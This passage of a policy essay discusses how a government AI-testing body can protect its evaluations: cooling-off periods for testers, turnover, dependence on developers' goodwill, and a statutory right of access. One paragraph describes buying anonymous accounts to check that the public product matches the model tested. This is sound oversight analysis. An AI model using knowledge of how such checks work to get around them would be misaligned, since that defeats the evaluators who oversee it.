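A government tester who joins an AI developer brings knowledge of the test questions and of competitors' unreleased models. American law limits what former officials can say to the government on a new employer's behalf about cases they handled, but they can usually take the job. Testers who hope for such a job can also soften their reports years before they leave.

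The simplest safeguard is a waiting period before testers can work on evaluations or model training at a company whose models they tested. A long ban would discourage applicants, and it would protect little because tests soon go out of date at the present pace. Six months on full pay might be enough, and colleagues could use that time to replace the questions the tester knew best. The body should also require staff to report job talks with a company as soon as they begin, and take them off that company's models the same day.

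Staff turnover reduces the amount of testing a monitoring body can do. If testers stay for two years on average, a team of 26 loses 13 a year. If each replacement needs three months to become useful, the team loses the work of more than three full-time testers each year. A government should therefore expect to recruit continuously and have at least two people who understand each test. Some turnover is useful, however, because testers who move to AI companies can improve the companies' own evaluations and know whom to call in government when something goes wrong.

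### Dependence on companies' goodwill

Egan and colleagues note that as long as companies share information voluntarily, the American centre's success depends on good relations with them. A tester who wants early access to the next model therefore has a reason to word this month's report gently. One remedy is to give the person who negotiates access no say over what the testers publish. The monitoring body can also announce, without giving a reason, whenever a developer ends or narrows the body's access, so that companies know withdrawing would attract attention.

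Powerful agencies depend on companies too. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 in June, when Anthropic shut the model off for everyone because of the government's own export controls. An agency can reduce the risk of losing access by using several suppliers, or by arranging to keep a tested model running on government computers. It should also buy ordinary accounts under other names and repeat a few tests on them, to check that the public product is the same model it was shown.

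None of these measures would give the body access to a model that a company has decided not to share, so it also needs a legal right of access. The OpenAI blueprint would first make the centre permanent by statute and have its director report to a cabinet member, then add compulsory testing once the centre has the staff. This order is sensible, because a centre with 15 people could not use a right of access on 36 models a year. But it also lets the government postpone compulsory testing indefinitely by never hiring the staff. Congress could prevent this by setting a start date for compulsory testing and paying to have the testers in place a year earlier.
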